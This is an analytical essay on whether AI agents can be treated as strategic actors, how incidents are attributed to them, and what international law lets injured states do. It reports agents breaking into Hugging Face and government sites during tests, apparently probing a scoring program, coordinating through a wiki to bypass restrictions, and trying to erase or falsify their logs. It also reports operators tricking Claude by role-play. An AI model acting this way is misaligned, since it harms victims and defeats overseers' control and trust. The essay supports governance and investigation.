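*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI system could be dangerous only if it were conscious. *Signals in the Noise* accepts that calling an AI system a "threat actor" risks anthropomorphism, but uses the term because it gives analysts a structured vocabulary. It warns that existing methods for analyzing threats assume human adversaries, while an AI agent may pursue goals that analysts cannot understand and may change tactics faster than they can respond.

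Avoiding anthropomorphism can also go too far. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, commended a book on AI and international relations theory for refusing to anthropomorphize AI, which at that time could not act beyond its programmed instructions. But Arsenault criticized it for not considering whether non-human agency could eventually challenge the assumption that states are the main actors. The Hugging Face agents carried out an attack that nobody had told them to, so the point about programmed instructions no longer holds and the criticism matters more.

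*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that lawmakers keep fitting AI into older categories such as products, platforms and infrastructure, each of which captures only part of what AI does. The proposal is based on how these systems function and does not attribute personhood or consciousness to them. It calls for institutions that check the power of AI systems much as branches of government check one another.

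The proposal's examples of societal actors include systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out financial trades. These systems can have great influence, but a bank can switch off its loan software, and the software does not act as an opponent to an applicant who reapplies, so being a societal actor is different from being a strategic one. The proposal may be useful for domestic regulation, but it relies on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers little guidance on how rival states should deal with an uncontrolled system.

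### Granting personhood piece by piece

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) starts from a problem close to the substation case: an AI system that pays its own server costs and causes harm years after its owner's death. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could then make contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

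Their main precedent is maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and, if its distant owner does not appear, sell it to pay for the harm it caused. They suggest a court could similarly seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software. They also cite New Zealand's Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor and which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle.

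Alexander and colleagues interpret such precedents differently. American courts heard *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828. The procedure let a court decide who should have the wine when its owners were absent or unknown, and nobody thought the casks had rights or responsibilities. Alexander and colleagues argue that when a river is made a legal person, that person is really an organization of people with duties towards the river. If they are right, a court could take the substation system's money and servers without making the system a person, and the ship precedent gives states little reason to grant the system standing.

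Alexander and colleagues argue that treating AI systems as objects could make the law incoherent as some of them become more autonomous and humanlike, and that suitably advanced and "individuated" systems might have to count as persons. Leibo and colleagues similarly require an AI person to be "addressable", so that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. Both proposals therefore depend on the AI system being a single, identifiable entity. This is harder to establish for an AI system than for a ship, because a ship that a court has arrested in Rotterdam cannot also be sailing off Singapore, while an AI system may have copies in both places.

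### Which mistake costs more

A government can wrongly classify an AI system as an actor or as a tool, and the harm from either mistake depends on what the government does next.

Planning for an AI system as a strategic actor usually costs little, even if it turns out not to be one. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing the substations for an adaptive opponent costs €2 million, and that an unprepared country would lose an extra €100 million if it faced one. Preparation would be worthwhile if the chance of facing such an opponent exceeded 2%. The real threshold could be even lower, because many of the same measures would also help against criminals and foreign spies.

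If a government negotiates with an AI system that it wrongly believes is acting on its own, it might pay a criminal gang or relieve a hostile state of blame, and others might learn that attacking substations brings rewards. But refusing to negotiate could prolong the blackout if nobody else can restore the power. Officials should therefore want good evidence that nobody is directing the system, but they cannot wait for certainty.

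Granting standing by mistake would probably be the hardest error to undo, because other parties would rely on that standing when signing contracts and settling claims. Withholding standing from a system that met all five conditions would do little harm at first, since the government could still plan against it and exchange messages with it. The case for granting standing could become stronger if courts or businesses needed a lasting arrangement that informal dealing could not provide, but no known system has come close to creating that need.

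The greatest danger is that officials treat planning against an AI system and assigning blame for its actions as one decision. A ministry that refuses to plan against the system, for fear of excusing its developer, leaves substations exposed. A prime minister who declares the system a hostile actor to get the substations protected may weaken the case against the developer's directors. The ministry can prepare for the system's next move while government lawyers pursue the directors, because neither step depends on the system being solely to blame.

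## How could a state find out whether an AI system acted on its own?

Government lawyers can confidently pursue the bankrupt firm's directors only if investigators can show that nobody else has taken over its system. Technical attribution means finding out which machines, software and people produced an event. Legal attribution, a separate matter for lawyers, means treating conduct as a state's own. In the cases of 2025 and 2026, outsiders could often tell that AI agents were at work, but they usually needed records from the company running the agents to learn whose they were and whether anyone had told them to break in.

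### From traces to motive

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the cyber conflict scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe three layers of attribution. At the tactical layer, analysts use technical evidence, such as malicious code, internet addresses and login times, to work out how the intruder got in. At the operational layer, they combine this evidence into a picture of the whole attack and the skills and resources it required. At the strategic layer, officials judge who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan treat the result as a judgment that can be more or less certain, and they argue that it depends partly on the political stakes.

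Investigators of ordinary attacks rely heavily on the attackers' habits. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya, malicious software that spread to 65 countries in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the evidence: a known password-stealing program, disk-wiping code from the same group's earlier operations, and servers that overlapped with an intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Any one of these could have been a coincidence or an imitation, but together they pointed to one group.

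### What AI changes

AI agents leave fewer clues of this kind. They do not follow regular working hours, they can write in almost any language, and thousands of customers may be renting the same model, so identifying the model does not identify the operator. If anyone can download the model, there may be no company with records of who used it. An agent's techniques can also change quickly. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, found that OpenAI's agents refined their methods within days, while human hackers typically need months or years, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026).

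Investigators may also trace an action to an AI model without learning whether a person ordered it. Suppose investigators at the fictional port seize the agent's server and find its original instruction, which is to get a client's cargo moving sooner. They now know which machine, software and client were involved, but they have no evidence that anyone ordered a break-in. The plan might have come from the agent itself, from another agent, or from a person who gave a further, unrecorded instruction.

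A hostile state could exploit this uncertainty. It could give an agent an innocent-sounding task that it expects the agent to complete by breaking in, then cite the written instructions as evidence that the attack was an accident. It could also imitate the 2026 incidents by staging a misconfigured test and having a company send an apologetic email.

A real accident can look just as suspicious. While collecting statistics, OpenAI's agents opened private accounts on a web analytics service, which concealed their searches, and created temporary email inboxes, one set to delete itself after 48 hours. A counterintelligence officer would probably see these as a spy's precautions, but an agent might use a disposable inbox because it is the quickest way to register for a website. Asymmetric could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate.

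Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the developer may keep that text. Human hackers rarely leave such a record. The text can be incomplete or misleading, but it may show when the agent's reasoning first mentioned breaking in and what purpose it gave.

### How investigators traced the agents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had used its own AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and had reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the attack came from a developer's own test. The company had not listed that possibility, so a government should be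 wary of starting with a fixed set of suspects.

Some of the best evidence came from a server that belonged to neither company, which the agents had taken over as a base. Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while fighting the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, for which the company used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions and compared them with its own records. This evidence let Hugging Face describe the attack in detail, but not identify who was running the agents.

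OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its own research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies connected their findings on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

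Decisive records are of limited use if nobody recognizes what they show, and OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. On 27 June, a monitoring alert had led its responders to agents that were misusing internal software during the same kind of hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Establishing the motive required still more access. Even after OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Its inference was close, but only because it already knew about the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could search about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents seemed more interested in finding out how the scoring program worked.

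Other agents left evidence in public. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face attack, independent researchers asked an AI model what kinds of website a restricted agent might still be able to write to, then searched such sites for signs of agents. They found thousands of messages on a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* (ICTbusiness) reports that about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Many other organizations also rent computers from Azure, so this suggested that the agents were OpenAI's but did not prove it. OpenAI then confirmed that they were, according to *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

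Transluce, a research lab that works on AI oversight, studied records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, and found agents targeting government sites. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes its main findings. Starting by 6 March, agents had apparently sent tens of thousands of queries through the service to avoid access restrictions. During ordinary data collection, some had also tried to hack an Australian public health website, a University of New Mexico library and Data USA, a statistics site. Transluce saw few attempts and no evidence that they had succeeded. Many of the queries sought the same data as the agents on the German wiki, and both kinds of activity dropped sharply on the same day. This suggested that the same operator was behind both, and OpenAI confirmed all three incidents.

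### A campaign with people in charge

Anthropic's evidence about an espionage campaign it reported in 2025 pointed to human operators. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it to a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against around thirty organizations. The operators first tricked Claude with extended role-playing, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. This deception is strong evidence of human direction, because an operator who lies to an agent about the purpose of its work clearly has a purpose of their own.

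Anthropic could see the deception because the group was using its service. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, the victims might have seen similar activity, but no company would have had the instructions. The deception also did not show which government, if any, employed the operators, so Anthropic needed other evidence to link them to China. Governments partly depend on companies choosing to share such evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says the company shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

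A government that runs the agents itself can find out by examining its own records. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what was happening. The institute had run the test 122 times and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs.

| Case | What the victim or outsiders could see | What settled whose agents they were | Who held that evidence |
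|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Little is public about what the victims noticed | Monitoring of Claude's use, along with evidence about the group | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | The attack in detail, and some of the agents' logs | Matching credentials and a shared storage account | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| German wiki | Messages, times and a link to Azure | OpenAI's confirmation | OpenAI |
| Sites that Transluce identified | Public scanning records | OpenAI's confirmation | OpenAI |
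| Medicare portal | Nothing until OpenAI's email | OpenAI's review of its own tests | OpenAI |
| British test | Unclear | The institute's own records | The UK government |

### What a government could have learned without the company

Asymmetric's investigation, which took its staff 48 hours and used only public data, gives some idea of what a government could have found out without OpenAI's help. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents appeared to be researching public health and other statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation. The firm counted 55 targeted websites, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and most of the data the agents collected was public, according to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. But some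 records were erased or inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

A foreign government could have concluded from the same data that many AI agents, mostly running on Microsoft's cloud, were answering research questions and sometimes attacking websites. It would have needed help from Microsoft, the US authorities or its own spies to find out which customer was renting the computers. It could not have told from the public record whether someone had ordered the attacks. It would also have received this information late, because OpenAI did not volunteer it and reporters and researchers found it months after the first queries. Reuters reported that company officials had known about the German wiki for weeks before the researchers published.

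Even the basic facts can remain unclear. After Australia announced the Medicare breach, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's code pointed to a data source that did not require a password, so the agent might not have had to bypass any security. Outsiders could not check because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Documents that later reached parliament suggest that the agent did more than follow the site's code to that data source.

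### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the port's investigators trace the agent to a shipping agency that they suspect is a front for a rival state. They assign a probability of 0.60 to the rival state being responsible, 0.30 to criminals being responsible, and 0.10 to an AI system acting on its own. A cloud provider then closes all the agency's accounts, but the attacks continue.

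The investigators think this had a 0.1 chance of happening if either the rival or criminals were responsible, because people who lose their accounts usually need time to set up new ones. They estimate the chance at 0.5 if an AI system was acting alone and had copies elsewhere. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the new observation under that explanation, then divides by the sum of these products.

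| Explanation | Before | Chance that attacks continue | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Criminals | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| AI system acting alone | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The autonomous explanation is now more than three times as likely as before, but the rival is still the leading suspect. Whether the government should strike the rival depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose that striking an innocent state does 100 units of harm and failing to strike a guilty one does 40. If *p* is the probability that the rival is guilty, the expected harm is 100 × (1 − *p*) from striking and 40 × *p* from holding back. Striking is better only if *p* is greater than 100/140, or about 0.71. The government should therefore hold back at the current probability of 0.43, and should have held back even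 at 0.60. To reach the threshold, it would need new evidence at least 3.3 times as likely if the rival is guilty as if it is not.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a guilty rival would probably stop when it lost its accounts. A rival that wanted the attack to look like the work of an uncontrolled AI system might have prepared backup servers to keep it going. If the investigators put the chance that a guilty rival's attack would continue at 0.4 instead of 0.1, the probability that the rival is guilty rises to 0.75, which is above the threshold. Any chance over one third would be enough. So the same observation can count for or against striking, depending on how much deception the investigators expect.

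The calculation also leaves out options such as warning the rival privately or collecting more evidence while engineers protect the cranes. If the loss from waiting a week is much less than 40, the government should require a higher probability before it strikes, though no probability would by itself make a strike lawful.

### Identifiers, logs and duties to disclose

An agent identifier is a credential that an AI agent presents when it connects to another system, so that others can trace the agent to its operator. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that organizations manage such credentials badly, although software identities now outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to 1. Agents also pass tasks and credentials to one another, and systems rarely check these handovers cryptographically. One proposal would create a verifiable record of every handover.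 A US standards body began a project on identifying and authorizing agents in 2026.

Identifiers would help most when the operator has nothing to hide. If OpenAI's agent had presented one to the Medicare portal, Australian officials could have known whom to call in June, provided someone was checking. A spy agency would leave the identifier off or use someone else's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and forged others, so an uncontrolled system might also use a stolen or forged identifier. An identifier would also not show whether the operator had ordered the attack.

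States could require companies to keep logs that bear more directly on motive, including an agent's instructions, reasoning and network connections. The agents must not be able to alter these records. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their activity logs during internal tests. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, although only in small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. The transcripts also didn't record when each action occurred, so the investigators had to estimate the times. A good rule would therefore require both secure storage and accurate times, because investigators need both to match a developer's records with a victim's. It would also have to limit access to the logs, because they may contain customers' private conversations.

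Existing duties to disclose fall mainly on victims. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, European data protection law generally requires an organization to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, whether a person or a machine caused it. Australia's experience shows that this approach is weak because victims cannot report what they have not noticed. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, although whether an incident counts as serious depends on its consequences.

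A strict reporting duty on developers could have shortened the four weeks OpenAI took to email the Australian government after documenting the Medicare breach. Catching such a breach sooner would also require a duty on developers to review their agents' activity regularly.

Joint investigation is the most promising way to establish motive, because it lets outsiders see records they could not obtain alone. How much they learn depends on the terms of access. Wijk and colleagues could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems directly or question the main model involved. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that the report disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. A foreign government would probably want more access than this, and a company or its home government would have reasons to offer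 less.

### Three levels of attribution

Malik and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution, in their narrower sense, identifies the state whose system carried out an operation. Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander that deployed the system. Command attribution determines whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to prevent unlawful ones. A finding at one level does not establish the others, so officials who have traced a server to a foreign ministry cannot assume that the minister gave an order. The paper quotes the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of international law in cyberspace, according to which an attack's origin in government computers is "usually insufficient evidence" that the state was behind it.

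The scheme helps keep these claims apart, but its own examples show that outsiders can rarely establish anything beyond the first level. Malik and colleagues consider the technical evidence strong for Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, but no public record shows who authorized its use. For NotPetya, they found no public documentation of who deployed the software or who authorized it to spread beyond Ukraine. The technical evidence is weak for Volt Typhoon, a campaign against US infrastructure that the US government attributes to China, because the intruders mostly used tools already on their victims' computers.

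A larger problem for AI incidents is that every level assumes a state is involved. A company was behind the Hugging Face attack, and there may be nobody behind the substation system. Investigators would need to add at least the possibilities that a private operator ran the system without intending the attack and that no one could control it at the time. They would also need to keep looking for evidence that a state ordered the attack even after finding a plausible accidental cause, since the state could have arranged that too.

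### Would a rival believe the result?

Australia accepted OpenAI's explanation, but a rival state might suspect a cover story. Schneier predicted that there would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face.

Some features of the Hugging Face attack would count against the suspicion that OpenAI was covering for its own state. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to hacking tests, which would be of little interest to most spies. OpenAI also stopped using the research model and halted work on models derived from it, an expensive step if it was only pretending that something had gone wrong. But the agents had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network and internal messages, which a spy would want, and a rival would struggle to confirm from outside that OpenAI had really shut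 the model down.

Evidence that the victim collected independently would be more convincing than a confession. Hugging Face had already identified the stolen credentials and the storage account when OpenAI contacted it, so each company could check the other's version of events. Two rival governments could give sealed copies of their findings to a third party before exchanging them, so that neither could adjust its evidence to fit the other's.

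A match of this kind could persuade a rival that it had identified the right operator, but it could not prove that nobody had ordered the attack, because the company might have withheld the relevant instructions. Before settling that question, the rival can ask the company to stop the agents, list every system they entered and hand over the stolen data. These demands would be reasonable whether the attack was an accident or an operation disguised as one.

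## What does international law allow an injured state to do?

A government can ask a company to stop its agents and hand over stolen data without any legal ground. If the company refuses, the government needs a legal ground for any response that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty or disabling servers in another country. Some of these grounds exist only if another state has broken international law, so government lawyers would probably first ask whether any state is responsible for what the agent did.

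### When an agent's conduct counts as a state's own

Most of the rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. A state is responsible when an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

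Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and spy agencies. Under Article 5, it is also responsible for the conduct of other bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm running a border checkpoint, when they act in that role. The state remains responsible under Article 7 even if any of these bodies exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions.

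Under these rules, the attack during the British test in July 2026 would probably count as British conduct, even though nobody at the UK AI Security Institute wanted it. The institute is part of the government and was running the model. Whether Britain also breached an obligation would depend on where the project's maintainer was and on an unresolved dispute about sovereignty.

Under Article 8, a state answers for private persons, including companies, only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for such control in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed, trained, armed and supplied the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that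 the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The United States was still responsible for what its own people had done, including laying mines in Nicaraguan ports.

A government that funds an AI company, buys its models or licenses its data centers is therefore not responsible for a break-in by the company's agent. The case is harder if a ministry hires a company to collect foreign statistics and the company's agent hacks a website to get them. The International Law Commission considers that a state giving lawful instructions does not normally accept the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully, unless the unlawful act was really incidental to the mission. Before 2026, the ministry could have called the hacking a bizarre departure from the contract, but that argument is less convincing now that several research agents have done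 it.

A state can also become responsible afterwards, under Article 11, by acknowledging private conduct and adopting it as its own. The leading case arose from the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. In 1980, the International Court of Justice found that the militants had not been acting for Iran when they stormed the embassy, although Iran had broken its duty to protect it. After the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and declared that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah. The court held that the continuing occupation was an act of the Iranian state from that point. A government would be in a similar position if it announced that a company's AI agent would stay inside a foreign network until the other side made concessions. Merely failing to condemn the break-in would not make the government responsible for it.

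| Case | Is the agent's conduct a state's own? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| State-directed | Yes, if a state agency runs the agent or directs a front company that does | Proof that the agency had no part in the operation |
| Company | Usually not | State instructions, effective control, delegated governmental powers or later adoption |
| Uncontrolled | Usually not | A state agency built or released it, or a state adopts what it does |
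| Self-sustaining | Usually not | The same, or a state begins giving it tasks |

### Whether autonomy breaks the link to a state

Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that the commission's articles recognize only human conduct, by people acting alone or together. If an operator formally supervises a system but has no real ability to influence it, there may be no conduct by that operator to attribute. But in her view, lawyers can always trace the outcome to other human choices, such as a developer's design or a commander's decision to deploy a system without checking that it was reliable.

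Other authors whom Boutin cites consider the problem overstated, because a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in their official capacity, with or without AI. This simpler view seems right for agents run by a ministry or an army, because switching on the agent is already official human conduct. Boutin usually reaches the same result with a longer argument. Her approach is more useful for deciding what the state did wrong, because she focuses on testing and procurement, and argues that a state can be responsible for failures at those stages before anyone uses the system.

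However, an outcome can be traceable to a human without being traceable to a state. The people who trained the hypothetical substation system worked for a small private firm that went bankrupt. Their choices may explain everything the system does, but no state organ made those choices.

Haataja's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (2024) treats autonomous cyber software as a tool, not a separate legal entity. Haataja sees autonomy as a form of control that people exercise in advance, by setting the software's goal before they switch it on. Whether its use is legal generally depends on its effects in other states. This rule is sensible for the software Haataja had in mind, which armed forces would choose and deploy. It does not cover uncontrolled systems well, because the control exercised in advance may have been a bankrupt firm's instruction to trade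 computing capacity. Haataja also wrote that such systems would be unable to define their ultimate goals for the foreseeable future. The Hugging Face attack does not clearly refute that, since the agents were still trying to pass a test that people had set.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, from the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, takes the opposite view. It says that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harms but not for an agent's unpredictable behavior. This is fair for a company's agent but too broad for one run by a ministry. As Boutin notes, state responsibility does not generally require intent or fault, although particular rules, such as the ban on genocide, do.

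The legal effect of an accident depends on which rule the state is accused of breaking. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), the opacity of AI systems makes tests based on intention hard to apply and strengthens a trend towards judging cyber operations by their consequences. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether the UN Charter's ban on force requires intention. One of Buchan's examples is a drone that is sent to kill a terrorist in one country but mistakenly attacks a person across the border. Lawyers have seldom had to answer this question, because a state that fires a missile normally means to, and the missile plainly caused the damage. An injured state would prefer a rule that doesn't require intention, because it can document physical damage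 much more easily than it can prove what foreign officials intended.

### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

If no state directed the agent, the injured state can still ask whether another state breached its duty of due diligence, which is the duty to take reasonable care that activity under its control does not seriously harm other states. A state that took reasonable care has not breached this duty, even if it failed to prevent the harm.

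An early case arose from the American Civil War, when a shipyard near Liverpool built a cruiser, later named the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy even though Britain was neutral. American diplomats warned the British government, but it acted too slowly to stop the ship from sailing in July 1862. The *Alabama* captured or destroyed more than 60 vessels. In 1872, arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by this ship and others. They held that a neutral government should take care in proportion to the risk that its failure would create for the warring parties. The award is a weaker precedent than it looks because Britain had agreed by treaty to let the arbitrators apply certain rules, while denying that those rules had been law in 1862.

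The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 provides a broader principle. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched the channel closely. It also found that Albania should have warned the ships. The court held that every state has an obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. The court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines simply because it controlled the territory. But since a victim can rarely investigate inside another country, the court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence.

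In a due diligence claim, an injured state would not have to prove that anybody ordered the attack, only that the host state knew of it and did too little. This makes such claims well suited to AI incidents in which investigators can find the servers but not the motive.

States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but listed this among voluntary norms. Britain has argued that the voluntary wording shows there is no binding rule specific to cyberspace, and Israel and New Zealand have also expressed doubts. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept a binding duty, as does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" imposes a duty to take care over AI agents. Those who accept the duty seem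 to have the better argument, because the court's reasoning in 1949 was not specific to mines or the sea. But they still have little agreement on how much care is enough, and the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts did not think states had to monitor all the networks on their territory.

Australia would have struggled to use this duty against the United States over the Medicare portal. There is no sign that American officials knew of the breach while it was happening, and the agent finished within hours. A complaint about poor supervision of AI testing would have been more likely to succeed, particularly for any break-in after July 2026, when the Hugging Face attack made the danger public. As far as the public record shows, Australia made neither complaint.

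### Whether entering a computer violates sovereignty

An injured state also has to identify the obligation that was breached. This is fairly easy if an agent crashes a country's power grid. It is harder with the 2026 agents, which mostly read files and left, because states disagree about whether such an intrusion breaks international law even when another state carries it out. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three camps, which would treat the Medicare intrusion differently if a government had been running the agent.

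| Position | Who holds it | When an intrusion violates sovereignty | The Medicare portal, if a state had run the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | France, the African Union's 55 members and others | Whenever a state enters without authorization | A violation |
| Based on effects | The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Japan and most Western states | When it causes damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental functions | Probably not a violation |
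| Preserving freedom to operate | Britain; the United States has avoided a clear position | Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule here | No violation on Britain's view |

The entries in the last column are inferences. The entry for the effects-based camp is the least certain, because Services Australia closed the portal afterwards and Australia could argue that this was a loss of function.

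Britain relies instead on the ban on intervention, which covers coercing another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. This rule is hard to apply to a stray agent because, as a Lawfare article on AI and foreign interference points out, it assumes that harmful acts are purposeful and attributable to a state.

Kurosaki, a Japanese law professor who has advised his government, argues that customary law is moving towards the strict position. He focuses on states that steal AI models or corrupt the data used to train them. These acts may not cause any immediate damage, so under the looser positions a victim might have no legal complaint. The United States and Britain now describe AI infrastructure as vital to their security, but have kept the legal threshold high to protect their own spying. He also argues that frequent hacking by China and Russia does not weaken the rule,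 because they deny it and do not claim a right to do it.

He may be right about the direction, since the African Union's position alone adds 55 states. But he acknowledges that custom depends particularly on the practice of the states most affected, which include the two whose governments have resisted the rule. Until those governments change their positions, an injured state that takes the strict view cannot be confident that others will share it.

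*Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by Tsvetelina van Benthem, assumes that states have a legal obligation to respect each other's sovereignty, though this is disputed. Van Benthem considers a state that uses an AI model to defend its networks. Without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, the model starts an operation that interferes with another state. She asks whether breaching the obligation requires intent. She also asks whether designating data centers as critical infrastructure, as Britain did in 2024, affects how the obligation applies to them.

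Her example shows that the strict position also restricts victims, because the more protection a state claims for its own computers, the more often it will need a legal excuse to enter computers in other states. A victim might want to enter a foreign server and delete the copies of an agent that is attacking it. On the strict view, that is itself a violation of sovereignty, however careful the victim's engineers are. Japan has authorized its officials to access and neutralize hostile systems remotely, and Kurosaki notes that Japan relies on the leeway the effects-based position allows.

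### Countermeasures need a responsible state

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state takes against another state to make that state end or repair its breach of international law. For example, a state whose port has been attacked might suspend the landing rights that a treaty gives to the responsible state's airlines. Under Articles 22 and 49, the suspension is not wrongful if the other state really is responsible for a breach. Before acting, the injured state must normally demand that the breach stop. Its measures must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible.

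Countermeasures excuse a state only for breaching an obligation it owes to another state, so they cannot be aimed at a company or an AI system. Neither is likely to owe the injured state anything under the law of state responsibility, and the International Law Commission expressly left aside the responsibility of non-state entities. An injured state that wants to act against a foreign server must justify this to the state where the server is located. It can justify the action as a countermeasure only if that state has itself breached an obligation, for instance by ignoring its duty of due diligence.

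If a state takes countermeasures against another state that turns out not to be responsible, the injured state has committed the first breach, even if its mistake was honest. In the earlier port example, there was a 43% chance that the rival was responsible, so countermeasures against it would more likely than not have been unlawful, even without the use of force. The risk of error is also a strong reason not to automate the response. Haataja warns that an automatic "hack-back", in which defensive software strikes at the apparent source of an attack, would require complex legal and factual judgments, and that mistakes could escalate a conflict.

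Even if no state is responsible, the injured state can use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. These may persuade a reluctant host state to act, but they do not directly affect the agent.

### Consent and necessity

Consent is the simplest legal basis for acting against an agent on another state's territory. If the host state agrees, foreign engineers can enter servers there, or the host state's own police can seize them, and the injured state has no violation to justify. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries jointly took down the infrastructure of Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. A cloud provider can also delete an agent's copies itself, but foreign officials who want to do so need the host state's consent even if the provider agrees.

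Necessity, under Article 25, can excuse an act against a state that has done nothing wrong. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the state affected. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the danger, and a state that does use it may still have to pay for the damage it causes. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested.

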